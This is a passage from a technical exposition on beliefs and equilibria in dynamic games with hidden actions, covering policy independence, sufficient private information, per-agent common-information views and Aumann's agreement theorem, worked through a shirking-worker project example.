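Bayes' rule applied to what agent 1 actually did gives the correct belief, 1/2, and the condition for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is well defined, since it compares expected utilities without using a shared belief. But the shared belief was supposed to replace the long record of observations, so that agents could evaluate their choices one period at a time. To check the prediction this way, we need agent 1's expected payoff after shirking, which we can't compute from the shared belief. By contrast, a team that considers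 letting agent 1 shirk recomputes the whole table for the new prescription, and the right-hand column then contains 1/2 and 1/2.

In the second part of their 2018 work, Tavafoghi and colleagues keep a single shared belief for games. If agents commonly observe something the prediction rules out, the new belief must give positive probability to all private information that could have arisen. This requirement doesn't help with the project, because "no success" has probability 3/4 under the prediction, so Bayes' rule applies as usual and puts zeros in the right-hand column. Their 2023 paper uses a separate belief for each agent, which doesn't assume what that agent did in the past.

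### A signal that surprises only one agent

Suppose both agents expect agent 1 to shirk, but agent 1 secretly works and the project succeeds. Agent 1 gave success a probability of 1/4 beforehand and now knows that the project is good. But success has probability zero under the prediction that agent 1 shirks, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero before anyone conditions on private information, and the entire shared belief is undefined.

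In this small model, agent 2 can work out what happened, since only work on a good project brings a success. But Bayes' rule applied to the prediction does not give this conclusion, which depends on recognizing that the prediction was wrong. In a larger model, several deviations might explain the same signal, and agent 2 would need another rule for choosing among them. A signal can also be impossible from one agent's point of view and ordinary from another's, so Ouyang and colleagues check separately for each agent whether it could have occurred.

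### What an agent's own belief depends on

After shirking, agent 1 believes that the project is good with probability 1/2, whether it had planned to shirk all along or had tossed a coin. Control theorists call this the policy-independence property of beliefs. They first knew it for a single agent, and Tavafoghi and colleagues extend it to several agents who forget nothing. For any two strategies g^i and h^i that can lead agent i to the record (p^i, c),

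P(x, p^{-i} | p^i, c) under g^i and g^{-i} = P(x, p^{-i} | p^i, c) under h^i and g^{-i}.

The probability of any complete course of events is a product of factors from chance, the other agents' strategies, and agent i's own strategy. The factors from agent i's strategy are the probabilities with which it selected the actions agent i took, and they depend only on agent i's own record. Once that record is fixed, these factors are the same for every possible state x and every p^{-i}, so they cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. The other agents' strategies do not cancel, because agent i does not know what the others saw and did.

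In the project, let q be the probability with which agent 1 works. Before rescaling, the four possible combinations with no success have these probabilities:

| | Agent 1 worked | Agent 1 shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Good project | q/4 | (1 − q)/2 |
| Bad project | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |

Within the left column q cancels and the probability of a good project is 1/3. Within the right column 1 − q cancels and the probability is 1/2. Only someone who doesn't know the action needs to know q:

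| Value of q | P(good), given no success | P(good), given no success and work | P(good), given no success and shirking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0/0 |
| 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0/0 | 1/2 |

The second column always describes agent 2's position. It would also describe agent 1's if agent 1 forgot whether it had worked, since it would then have to infer its own action from its strategy. This is why the property requires agents to remember everything.

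No single distribution can give both agents exactly correct beliefs, because agent 1's belief after shirking is defined only if shirking has positive probability, and agent 2's belief is correct only if that probability is zero. Suppose we assume that agent 1 shirks by mistake with a small probability ε. Agent 1's belief after shirking is then well defined and correct, but agent 2's belief becomes (1 + ε)/(3 + ε) instead of 1/3. The error shrinks with ε, but Ouyang and colleagues warn that payoffs need not vary continuously with these beliefs, so even a small error can change what an agent should do.

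Under policy independence, agent 1's belief is the same for every strategy that could have produced its record. A secret deviation can still change which record agent 1 has, and it does not change how agent 2 interprets the common information. In the project, there are two beliefs after such a deviation, 1/3 and 1/2. Tavafoghi and colleagues therefore read too much into policy independence when they take it to mean that an agent cannot mislead the others and create "dual beliefs", one based on the prediction and another based on its private strategy.

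### Economic models of hidden effort

Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, analyse a richer version of the project, in which agents work together on an uncertain project without seeing one another's efforts. Economists call this "moral hazard in teams", but the agents have their own interests, so in the terms used here they are playing a game. Bonatti and Hörner find that free-riding makes the agents work less and put work off. Until the project succeeds, effort keeps declining but never stops, and adding agents delays success. Deadlines help, but better monitoring may not.

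With several workers, the beliefs can differ even more. Suppose that two agents can work on the project and each expects the other to work. If the project is good, each agent's work independently brings a success with probability 1/2. After no success, an agent who worked thinks the project is good with probability (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/2) = 1/5. An agent who secretly shirked holds 1/3, because it still assumes that the other worked. If both secretly shirked, each holds 1/3 and thinks that the other holds 1/5, while an observer who saw both shirk would hold 1/2. A deviator's belief is therefore correct only if the others acted as predicted.

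Whether a player can deviate in secret depends on the source of the private information. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) classifies *Collaborating* as a model with hidden actions and observed payoffs. It also mentions a model by Murto and Välimäki with private payoffs and public actions, in which players decide when to leave for good. Those players can still learn different things, but the others see any deviation.

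Li (2026) tracks the deviator's belief in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*. A principal pays an agent bonuses for success on a project of unknown quality but cannot see whether the agent works. As in the example above, an agent who works without success becomes more pessimistic, while one who shirks does not. Li compares the payoff of an obedient agent with that of a shirker, who is more optimistic and so values the later bonuses more. To deter shirking, the early bonuses must more than cover the cost of the work. In the two-period example, the first bonus of 6 is worth 1.5 in expectation to an agent whose work costs 1.

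Li's agent may also privately obtain a finding, such as a promising microscope reading, that proves the project is good. Li concludes that making such findings more likely can leave both the principal and the agent worse off. When findings are more likely, an agent who works and finds nothing has stronger evidence against the project. An agent who shirks avoids this bad news, so shirking can become more tempting.

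The analysis is easier because a finding is conclusive, so all agents who have one hold the same belief, however much they worked before. If findings are only suggestive, an agent can still stay more optimistic by shirking after it has found something. Li finds this case harder to characterise in general, because the agent can combine shirking with hiding findings in many ways.

Agents can also disagree when nobody deviates. Bonatti and Hörner, in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, study projects in which news arrives as public breakdowns. When actions are hidden, the agents choose at random when to stop in the only symmetric equilibrium, and their beliefs diverge even though they all follow the equilibrium. When actions are observable, the agents do not randomise and welfare improves.

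A single shared belief can represent this kind of disagreement. Suppose agent 1 works with probability 1/2 in the two-agent project with one worker. After no success, agent 2's belief is 3/7, while agent 1's is 1/3 if he worked and 1/2 if he didn't. All three beliefs can be computed from one distribution because the prediction gives both actions positive probability. The 0/0 problem arises only for actions that the prediction excludes.

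### Whether incentives are the cause

In an equilibrium no agent has an incentive to deviate, but we need the deviator's belief to establish that. If both bonuses are 6, for example, agent 1 expects 0.5 from working in both periods and 0.5 from shirking first, so it has no reason to deviate. We used the belief of 1/2 to calculate the second figure. Ouyang and colleagues therefore cannot be quite right when they attribute the difference between games and teams to agents having an incentive to deviate from their predicted strategies in a game but not in a team.

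Now suppose agent 2 has the same utility as agent 1, so the two form a team. Checking whether agent 1's strategy is a best response to agent 2's still takes the same calculation. We still need to know what agent 1 would believe after shirking without telling agent 2, and the belief built from "agent 1 works" still gives 0/0. The older method of improving a team's strategies one member at a time requires this check, but the coordinator avoids it by comparing complete plans that every member would know.

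The single belief fails when we have to evaluate a change that one agent makes alone and the others do not take into account. Conflicting interests alone don't make it fail, since it is correct for agents with different utilities as long as they know one another's strategies. But conflicting interests explain why we so often have to evaluate such changes in games. A firm cannot count on its rival to follow a plan that costs the rival money, so before it relies on a prediction, it has to work out what the rival could gain by secretly deviating.

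## Summarising what each agent knows privately

To judge a secret deviation, an agent needs a belief about the state and about what the other agents privately know. Because that private information grows every period, Ouyang and colleagues replace each agent i's private information P^i_t with a summary S^i_t before they build beliefs from common information.

### Three conditions

A set of summaries, one for each agent, is sufficient private information if it meets three conditions:

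1. All agents know the function that produces each summary: S^i_t = ζ^i_t(P^i_t, C_t).
2. Each agent can update its summary from the previous one and the latest news: S^i_t = φ^i_t(S^i_{t−1}, Y^i_t, Z_t, A^i_{t−1}). All agents know this function too.
3. The summary gives the same belief about the state and the other agents' summaries as the full private information would: P(x_t, s^{-i}_t | s^i_t, c_t) = P(x_t, s^{-i}_t | p^i_t, c_t).

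The third condition must hold for every strategy profile in which the agents act only on their summaries and the common information, and for every record that can arise under that profile.

The first condition lets the other agents reason about a summary they cannot see, because they know which values it might take and how those values come about. The second lets an agent discard the rest of its record, because it won't need old reports to work out tomorrow's summary. The third ensures that the discarded material would not have changed the agent's beliefs.

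Suppose the project from the previous section, with one worker, runs for many periods until it succeeds. Agent 1's private information is the list of periods in which it worked. It can replace the list with k, the number of those periods. After k periods of work without success, the probability that the project is good is

1/(1 + 2^k),

which is 1/2 for k = 0, 1/3 for k = 1 and 1/5 for k = 2. It makes no difference when the work took place. Agent 1 adds one to k whenever it works, and agent 2 has no private information that agent 1 would need to predict. In period 10 there are 512 possible lists but only ten possible values of k.

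Agent 1 can't also drop k. If it works with probability 1/2 in the first period and then forgets whether it worked, its belief after no success is 3/7, as in the previous section, instead of 1/3 or 1/2, so the third condition fails.

Ouyang and colleagues also show that policy independence still holds after the compression. An agent who has secretly deviated can therefore still form a correct belief from its summary, as long as the others follow the prediction.

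### Why the summaries must fit together

We can't choose the summaries one agent at a time, because the third condition for each agent refers to the other agents' summaries. Suppose both dispatchers hear last night's football score from their drivers. The score has no effect on traffic, so both can forget it, though they can also both remember it. But if only the rival remembers it, the rival might use the bridge whenever the home team wins. A dispatcher who has forgotten the score would then predict the rival less well than one who remembered it, so the third condition fails for that dispatcher.

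Ouyang and colleagues call summaries that pass together "mutually consistent", and note that more than one such set may exist. An agent has to track information that helps predict the state or what the others still use, but it can ignore anything that only helps predict details the others have dropped.

In the first part of their 2018 work, Tavafoghi and colleagues reach the same idea in two steps. They first suppose that the other agents follow fixed sequences of actions, whatever they observe. An agent then needs only information relevant to its own future utility, so it can ignore the football score. In the second step, the other agents respond to what they observe, so the agent's summary must also be good enough to predict their summaries.

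One of their examples is a communication system in which two encoders observe related sources and send symbols to a receiver over noisy channels. The receiver keeps everything that arrives. Each encoder can forget most of its old observations, but it needs a belief about which symbols the receiver has received from it, because the receiver still uses those symbols. It also keeps a belief about a hidden factor that links the two sources, which helps it predict the other encoder. A summary can therefore consist partly of probabilities.

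Tang and colleagues distinguish this mutual sufficiency from unilateral sufficiency, in which an agent's summary is enough even if the others use everything they know.

It is easy to drop too much. In the second part of the 2018 work, Tavafoghi and colleagues consider the case in which every agent secretly sets one component of the state and receives noisy private readings of the whole. They propose that each agent keep only its last action and its latest reading. In general, this does not meet their own conditions. Suppose agent 2 chooses 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss and then repeats the same action every period. The strategy is allowed, because agent 2's last action is part of its summary. Agent 1's readings of that action are correct with probability 0.8, independently of one another, and the last two were both 1. From the latest reading alone, agent 1 would believe with probability 0.8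 that agent 2 chose 1. From both readings the probability is

0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 16/17, or about 0.94.

Agent 1 therefore needs the older reading as well, because agent 2 still uses an action on which that reading bears.

### What agents can forget in some familiar cases

How much the agents can discard depends on how the state moves and on who sees the actions:

| Setting | Private information in period t | Sufficient summary |
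|---|---|---|
| One player sees the state exactly, the other sees nothing of it, and both see all actions | Informed player: all states so far. Uninformed player: nothing | Informed player: the current state. Uninformed player: nothing |
| Each agent sees its own part of the state exactly, the parts evolve independently given the actions, and all agents see the actions | The agent's own states so far | The agent's own current state |
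| All agents see the actions at once, and each other's observations after d periods | The agent's last d observations | The same d observations |

In the first setting, the future depends on the current state, not on how it arose. Old states also don't help the informed player predict the uninformed player, who has seen only the actions, which are common information. The informed player's private information can therefore be summarised by the current state. If the state takes one of two values, the informed player could have seen 1,024 different histories by period 10, but the summary has only two values. With two actions available, the number of prescriptions for this player falls from 2^1024 to four.

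The second setting would fit the depots if the state were the number of working vans at each depot and everyone could see how many vans each depot sends out. A dispatcher who remembers last week's breakdowns would then know no more about the rival's fleet than the public record shows.

Hidden actions can spoil this. Suppose the map shows a jam on the bridge. A dispatcher who sent two vans will suspect that the rival sent many and therefore has many in working order. One who sent twenty will attribute the jam to its own vans and learn much less about the rival. The dispatcher therefore has to remember how many it sent. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the parts can lose their independence in this way when actions are unobservable.

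But a short summary is sometimes possible with hidden actions too. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, Alice sees a state equal to −1 or 1 and secretly keeps it or flips its sign. Bob has no private information. Once Alice knows the new state, she can forget the old one and what she did.

With delayed sharing, each agent keeps all its private information. Tavafoghi and colleagues assume no particular structure for the state or the observations in this setting, so any of an agent's recent observations might matter. An agent's private information doesn't keep growing, even though none of it is dropped from the summary.

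A single agent can always use its belief about the current state as a summary. With several agents, there is no general method for finding a good one. Tavafoghi and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions only allow us to check a guess, and they leave open whether every problem has mutually consistent summaries that stop growing. The full private information always satisfies the conditions, so some sufficient summary always exists, but it may be no shorter than the original record.

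### Why teams need a stricter summary

Tavafoghi and colleagues originally designed their definition to preserve a team's optimum. It has four conditions. An agent must be able to update its summary recursively. The summary must predict the other agents' summaries as well as the agent's full private information does, and it must do the same for the agent's expected utility from any joint action. The remaining condition concerns all the agents together:

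P(s_{t+1}, z_{t+1} | p_t, c_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1}, z_{t+1} | s_t, c_t, a_t)

Here p_t lists all the agents' private information and s_t lists their summaries. Taken together, the summaries must predict the next summaries and the next common observation as well as all the private information would. Tavafoghi and colleagues explain that agents who signal to one another need a consistent view of future public events.

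Ouyang and colleagues leave this condition out of their definition for games. Their third condition implies the conditions on utility and on the other agents' summaries, but it applies to each agent's information separately. They show that the difference matters with an example that uses the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise.

Two agents each privately see an independent fair bit, Y^1 or Y^2. The state X is the exclusive-or of the bits, and a later common observation reveals it. Ouyang and colleagues let the agents see the bits in the period when X arises. But their model requires independent noise in the agents' observations, which would rule out the example, so we can let the agents see the bits one period earlier.

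When X arises, an agent gives X = 1 a probability of 1/2 whether it remembers its own bit or has forgotten it, because the other agent's bit is equally likely to match its own or differ from it. If both agents forget their bits, neither has a summary for the other to predict, so the empty summary passes the game test. It fails the team test because the two bits together determine the announced value of X, while two empty summaries leave each value with probability 1/2.

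The example has no payoffs. As an illustration, suppose that both agents choose 0 or 1 before the announcement, and that each earns 1 if the exclusive-or of their actions equals X and 0 otherwise. Their expected earnings are:

| | Agent 2 always chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses its bit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always chooses 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 1 chooses its bit | 1/2 | 1 |

If both agents choose their bits, the exclusive-or of their actions is X by definition, so they always earn 1. If neither uses its bit, they earn 1/2. Yet both agents always choosing 0 is an equilibrium. When agent 2 always chooses 0, agent 1's action must equal X for them to earn 1, and agent 1's bit doesn't help it predict X. No rule for agent 1 therefore earns more than 1/2. The same is true of agent 2, so the bits help only if both agents use them.

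The team test detects this loss only because of the announcement, even though the announcement comes after the agents have acted and doesn't affect what they earn. Without the announcement, the team would still earn 1/2 when it could earn 1, but the empty summary would meet all four conditions, because the condition on utility covers only one agent's information at a time and each bit is worthless alone.

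As written, then, the four conditions do not always preserve the optimum, although Tavafoghi and colleagues state a theorem that they do. Their proof replaces what the agents have forgotten with random signals that have the same distribution. In this example the real bits determine X, but the replacements would be independent of it. Requiring all the summaries together to predict utility as well as all the private information does would rule out this case.

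The game test isn't meant to catch such losses. A team wants the best outcome its members could reach together, so it has to keep information that is useful only in combination. Ouyang and colleagues want to find some equilibrium they can compute one period at a time, and they say they are not concerned about equilibria lost through compression. In the example, choosing the bits is also an equilibrium, and both agents prefer it, but nobody can find it using empty summaries. Summaries that keep the bits also pass the game test, and they preserve both equilibria.

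## One belief per agent, which every agent can compute

The team's shared belief fails in a game because it gives probability zero to whatever a secret deviator has done. Ouyang and colleagues therefore compute a separate belief for each agent. Agent i's belief, π^i_t, is a probability distribution over the state and all the agents' private summaries. They compute it from the common information, assuming that the other agents have followed the predicted strategies. They treat agent i as if it had chosen every action with equal probability, so the belief allows for any past actions agent i may have taken.

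Each depot has its own view, which assumes that the other depot sent the predicted number of vans and allows for any number that the depot itself might have sent. Both dispatchers can compute both views, because the calculation needs only the model, the prediction and the traffic map. Each dispatcher then uses its private summary to find the case in its own view that applies to it.

### Updating a view

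In period 1 nobody has acted yet, so all the views are the same. They can differ from period 2 onwards.

Let π_t stand for the whole list of views, (π^1_t, ..., π^N_t), and let σ^j_t(a^j | s^j, π_t) be the probability that agent j takes action a^j under the prediction, given its summary and the views. When the common observation z arrives, the update of agent i's view starts with a number for every new state x′ and every new list of summaries s′:

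F^i(x′, s′, z) = Σ π^i_t(x, s) · (1/|A^i|) · Π_{j≠i} σ^j_t(a^j | s^j, π_t) · P(x′, y′, z | x, a) · 1{s′ = φ(s, y′, z, a)}

The sum runs over all old states x, old summaries s, joint actions a and new private observations y′. It multiplies five factors:

- π^i_t(x, s) is the probability of the old state and summaries in agent i's old view.
- 1/|A^i| is the probability of agent i's action, where |A^i| is the number of actions it can choose from.
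- Π_{j≠i} σ^j_t(a^j | s^j, π_t) is the probability that all the other agents take their parts of the joint action, if they follow the prediction.
- P(x′, y′, z | x, a) comes from the model. It is the probability that the old state and the joint action lead to the new state, the new private observations and the common observation.
- 1{s′ = φ(s, y′, z, a)} is 1 if the agents' update functions turn the old summaries and the latest news into s′, and 0 otherwise.

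Bayes' rule then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

π^i_{t+1}(x′, s′) = F^i(x′, s′, z) / (sum of F^i over all states and summaries)

The team's update had the same form but used every agent's agreed rule. Here, 1/|A^i| replaces agent i's rule.

The agents have to update all N views together, because the other agents' predicted actions can depend on any of them. Agent i's predicted strategy therefore indirectly affects agent i's view. The strategy does not appear in F^i, but the others use it to compute their own views, and then they act on those views. As Tavafoghi and colleagues put it in the first part of their 2018 work, an agent's belief depends on the strategy that the others assume it has, not on its actual strategy.

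### From a view to a private belief

Agent i gets its private belief by conditioning its view on its own summary:

P(x, s^{-i} | p^i, c_t) = π^i_t(x, s^i, s^{-i}) / (sum of π^i_t over all x and s^{-i}, with s^i held fixed)

Ouyang and colleagues prove that this is the correct belief whatever strategy agent i has followed, provided that the other agents have followed the prediction. This holds even if agent i has used details of its record that the summary leaves out.

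Policy independence lets us replace agent i's actual strategy with the uniform one without changing the agent's belief given its full record. The uniform strategy doesn't depend on anything the agent knows, so it is one of the strategies that use only summaries and common information. For those strategies, the third condition on sufficient private information ensures that the summary gives the same belief as the full record.

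In the project example, a worker secretly works or shirks, a partner pays, and both expect the worker to work. The partner makes no choice in period 1. The worker's summary in period 2 is whether it worked, and the partner has no private information. After no success, the two views are as follows:

| Project and action | Chance of no success | Worker's view before rescaling | Worker's view | Partner's view before rescaling | Partner's view |
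|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, worked | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Bad, worked | 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4 | 2/7 | 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Good, shirked | 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, shirked | 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |

In each product, the first factor is the probability of that kind of project and the second is the probability of the action. The worker assigns probability 1/2 to its own action, while the partner predicts that the worker will work for certain.

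A worker who worked uses the first two rows and believes the project is good with probability (1/7)/(1/7 + 2/7) = 1/3. One who shirked uses the last two rows and gets (2/7)/(2/7 + 2/7) = 1/2. The partner has nothing to condition on and reads 1/3 directly from its own view. When both agents used the partner's view, the shirker's belief came out as 0/0 instead of 1/2.

Suppose the worker can try again and there is still no success. Its summary is now k, the number of periods in which it worked, and the next update of its view gives:

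| k | Good project | Bad project | Worker's belief that the project is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/25 | 4/25 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/25 | 8/25 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/25 | 4/25 | 1/5 |

The row for k = 1 covers two histories, since the worker could have worked in either period.

If both agents can work on the project and each expects the other to do so, each view leaves a different agent's action open. After one period without success, the views are:

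| | Both worked | Only agent 1 shirked | Only agent 2 shirked | Both shirked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's view, good project | 1/11 | 2/11 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1's view, bad project | 4/11 | 4/11 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2's view, good project | 1/11 | 0 | 2/11 | 0 |
| Agent 2's view, bad project | 4/11 | 0 | 4/11 | 0 |

Conditioning these views gives the beliefs we found earlier, 1/5 for an agent who worked and 1/3 for one who secretly shirked. Both views assign probability zero to the case in which both agents shirked. These views are enough to test an equilibrium, because the test considers one agent's deviation at a time.

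### Why the uniform strategy is only a device

Nobody expects the worker to toss a coin between working and shirking. The views need some positive probability for each action so that they contain an entry for every deviation, and equal probabilities are a simple choice. If the worker's view used a probability of 0.9 for working, the table after one period without success would change, but the resulting beliefs would not:

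| Assumed probability of working | Good, worked | Bad, worked | Good, shirked | Bad, shirked | Belief after working | Belief after shirking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | 9/31 | 18/31 | 2/31 | 2/31 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The assumed probability cancels when the worker conditions on its own action, as in the argument for policy independence. Any value works except 0 and 1, which make one pair of entries zero.

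Other numbers in a view do depend on the assumed probability, and they may not be any agent's belief. In the uniform version, the worker's view gives a total probability of 3/7 that the worker worked, although the worker knows what it did and the partner is certain that it worked. To predict the worker's next move, the partner uses the partner's view to judge what the worker has done so far.

All the agents must use the same device, though, because they predict one another's actions by feeding the views into predicted strategies. If one agent computed the worker's view with 0.5 and another with 0.9, they could predict different actions from the same common information.

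The prediction sometimes makes the device unnecessary. For example, if both agents expect the worker to work with probability 0.9, the second row of the table also gives the partner's belief, so one belief is enough for both. This holds even if the worker secretly shirks with probability 1.

This works in general when the prediction gives every available action positive probability, whatever the agents' summaries. We can't choose such a prediction just for convenience, because an agent is willing to randomise only between actions it expects to be equally good. In the two-period version of the project, the worker's first choice met this condition when both bonuses were 6.

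### When the common observation should have been impossible

Now add an alarm to the project. It rings with probability 1/2 if the worker shirks, whether the project is good or bad, and never rings if the worker works. Both agents hear it, and both still expect the worker to work. After a period without success, the views are:

| | Good, worked | Bad, worked | Good, shirked | Bad, shirked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
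| Worker's view, alarm silent | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Partner's view, alarm silent | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker's view, alarm rings | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Partner's view, alarm rings | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

When the alarm stays silent, the worker's beliefs are still 1/3 after working and 1/2 after shirking. When it rings, Bayes' rule removes the entries for work from the worker's view, and the worker's belief is still 1/2.

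The partner's view has no such update. The alarm cannot ring if the worker follows the prediction, so every F in that view is zero. Ouyang and colleagues then reset the view to equal probabilities for all combinations of state and summaries, which gives the last row. They note that any other fixed distribution would also work.

The reset rule can be arbitrary because it never affects the deviator's own view. If the others follow the prediction, any common observation that occurs has positive probability in agent i's view, whatever agent i has done, so agent i's view is reset only after somebody else has deviated. The worker's belief therefore remains correct after shirking. Because the reset rule is fixed in advance, the worker also knows which view the partner will have if the alarm rings, and needs to know this to work out how the partner would respond.

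The reset doesn't make the partner's belief sensible. The last row gives probability 1/2 to the worker having worked, even though the alarm proves that it shirked. The uniform reset also discards what the partner knew about the project. If the project had been good with probability 0.9 at the start, that probability would still be 0.9 after shirking and an alarm, but the reset would change it to 1/2.

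Any reset is allowed, but whether a prediction is an equilibrium can depend on which reset is chosen. Suppose work costs the worker 1 unit, and the worker gets a bonus of 6 from a success in period 1 and a value of 2 from a second period of funding. After no success, the partner funds a second period only if it believes the project is good with probability at least 0.4.

- If the worker works, it expects 1/4 × 6 − 1 = 0.5. Without a success the partner's probability falls to 1/3, so there is no second period.
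- If the worker shirks and the reset is uniform, it expects 1/2 × 2 = 1. Half the time the alarm rings, the partner's probability becomes 1/2, and the funding continues.
- If the worker shirks and the reset puts all the probability on a bad project, it expects 0, because the funding stops whether or not the alarm rings.

The worker is therefore willing to work under the pessimistic reset but not under the uniform one. Ouyang and colleagues' method for finding equilibria is valid for any reset rule, but different rules can lead to different equilibria.

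The pessimistic reset is hard to defend, since the alarm is as likely to ring for a good project as for a bad one. The conditions in the second part of the 2018 work by Tavafoghi and colleagues would not entirely exclude it. After a common observation that the prediction rules out, they allow only those combinations of state and summaries that some sequence of actions could have produced together with the common record. The partner would have to accept that the worker shirked, but could still be certain that the project was bad. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as Tang and colleagues describe it, places no restriction on beliefs after such events.

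Sequential equilibrium is stricter. In the definition Tang and colleagues use, the agents' expected payoffs from each point of the game must be the limit of what they would expect if everybody took every action with some positive probability. For the project, we imagine that the worker occasionally shirks by mistake. The worker doesn't know whether the project is good, so its mistakes are equally likely in both cases, and the partner's belief after an alarm must be 1/2.

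In this example, a better reset would copy the worker's new view into the partner's whenever the partner's own update fails, which is possible because the partner can compute the worker's view. After the alarm, the partner would then be certain that the worker had shirked and would believe the project good with probability 1/2, as sequential equilibrium requires. Copying would be less convincing in a game where several deviations could have set off the alarm, because the equal probabilities behind the worker's view would determine how likely the partner thought each deviation was.

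There is another gap if only the partner can hear the alarm. The common observation is then "no success", which the partner expected with probability 3/4, so there is no reset. But the partner's view gives probability zero to the partner having heard an alarm, so conditioning on that event gives 0/0. Tavafoghi and colleagues avoid this in the second part of their work by assuming that every sequence of private observations has positive probability, whatever the agents do. More broadly, whenever one agent can detect a deviation, they need everyone to be able to detect it at the same time from the common information.

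Ouyang and colleagues make no such assumption, and Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not require one. The partner can hear the alarm only if the worker has deviated. To judge that deviation, the worker needs to know how the partner is predicted to respond, but the partner need not have good reasons for responding that way. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium would require those reasons. With common observations, Ouyang and colleagues claim only a Bayesian Nash equilibrium and leave perfect Bayesian equilibrium as an open problem.

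### What a compressed strategy uses

Once the agents have these views, they no longer need the common record. But each agent needs the others' views as well as its own. A worker who has secretly shirked needs the partner's view to predict whether the partner will keep paying, and the partner needs the worker's view because the worker's next action may depend on it.

In period 10 of a longer project, a compressed strategy replaces the worker's private record with k and the common record with two tables, each containing 20 probabilities, one probability for each combination of project quality and k. The worker can still deviate to a strategy that uses its full record, and the prediction must also hold up against those deviations.

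The literature calls compressed strategies "sufficient information based". In period t, agent i's compressed strategy assigns probabilities to its actions from the following inputs:

- agent i's own private summary, s^i_t
- the views of all N agents, π^1_t, ..., π^N_t, including its own

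## How different beliefs can be common knowledge

A compressed strategy takes every agent's view as an input, so each agent has to work out all the views and rely on the others to get the same results. In the project with one worker, both agents expect the worker to work. After a period without success, a good project has a total probability of 3/7 in the worker's view and 1/3 in the partner's view. Both numbers are common knowledge. This seems to contradict Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now disagree.

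### The table and the row

All agents begin with the same initial distribution. When a common observation arrives, they apply the update formula to the observation, the old views and the predicted strategies. The formula, the observation and the predicted strategies are common knowledge, so the new views are too if the old ones were. Ouyang and colleagues note that this also holds when a view resets. Every agent can check whether an observation has probability zero in agent i's view, so they all know when that view resets.

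The other agents do not know which part of the table applies to agent i. For example, after two periods without success, the worker's table has a row for each possible value of k, the number of periods in which it worked. The partner can compute that the worker's belief is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/5 when k is 0, 1 or 2 respectively, but only the worker knows k.

Suppose both agents expected work in both periods, but the worker secretly shirked once:

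| Statement | Common knowledge? |
|---|---|
| The worker's view gives a good project with k = 1 a probability of 4/25 | Yes |
| If k = 1, the worker believes that the project is good with probability 1/3 | Yes |
| The partner believes that the project is good with probability 1/5 | Yes |
| k = 1 | No |
| The worker believes that the project is good with probability 1/3 | No |

The relevant cell of the meet of the partitions contains every history without success. The first three statements are true throughout that cell, and the last two are true only where k = 1. The partner's belief is common knowledge because the partner has no private information, so its view has only one row.

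The partner is also wrongly certain that the worker's belief is 1/5, because its view puts all the probability on k = 2. The tables are still correct, since they describe what follows from the prediction, whether or not the worker kept to it. When Ouyang and colleagues write that the agents' different beliefs are all common knowledge, they mean these tables, not the private beliefs that agents derive from them.

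### Aumann's theorem

Suppose two agents have the same prior p, and let A be an event. Their posteriors q_1 and q_2 are the probabilities of A given each agent's own information. By Aumann's theorem, if the values of q_1 and q_2 are common knowledge, they are equal.

The proof takes a few lines. Let P be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Agent 1's own cells P_1, ..., P_m divide P up exactly. If it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior is q_1, the posterior must be q_1 in every one of these cells, so

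p(A and P_j) = q_1 · p(P_j), for each j.

Adding up over j gives p(A and P) = q_1 · p(P). The same argument for agent 2 gives p(A and P) = q_2 · p(P), so q_1 = q_2.

Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann shows this with the four states α, β, γ and δ from the first section, now equally likely. Agent 1's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and agent 2's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. Let A be the event {α, δ} and let α be the true state. Then agent 1's posterior is 1/2, agent 2's is 1/3, and each knows the other's posterior. But agent 2 can't rule out γ, and in γ agent 1 couldn't rule out δ, where agent 2's posterior would be 1. Agent 2's posterior is therefore not common knowledge, so the two posteriors can differ.

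The project gives another example if both agents expect the worker to work with probability 1/2, and it does. After no success, the partner's belief of 3/7 is common knowledge, but the worker's, 1/3 after work and 1/2 after shirking, is not. The partner gives these cases probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7, and

3/7 × 1/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 3/7.

The average of the worker's possible beliefs equals the partner's belief, as the proof requires. The worker and the partner can disagree only because the worker's belief varies within the cell.

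If the worker announced a belief of 1/2 and the partner trusted the announcement, the partner would infer that the worker had shirked and would also adopt a belief of 1/2. Aumann observes that people who exchange posteriors like this will keep revising them until they agree. But the partner has to trust the worker's announcements, and a worker who wants more funding has a reason to announce whichever belief keeps the partner hopeful.

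### Why the views can differ

Aumann's agents have different information and the same prior. The views have it the other way round. Both use only the common information, but they start from different probabilities for the worker's action:

- The worker's view answers the question "How likely is a good project, given no success, if the worker tossed a fair coin to decide whether to work?" The answer is 3/7.
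- The partner's view answers the question "How likely is a good project, given no success, if the worker worked?" The answer is 1/3.

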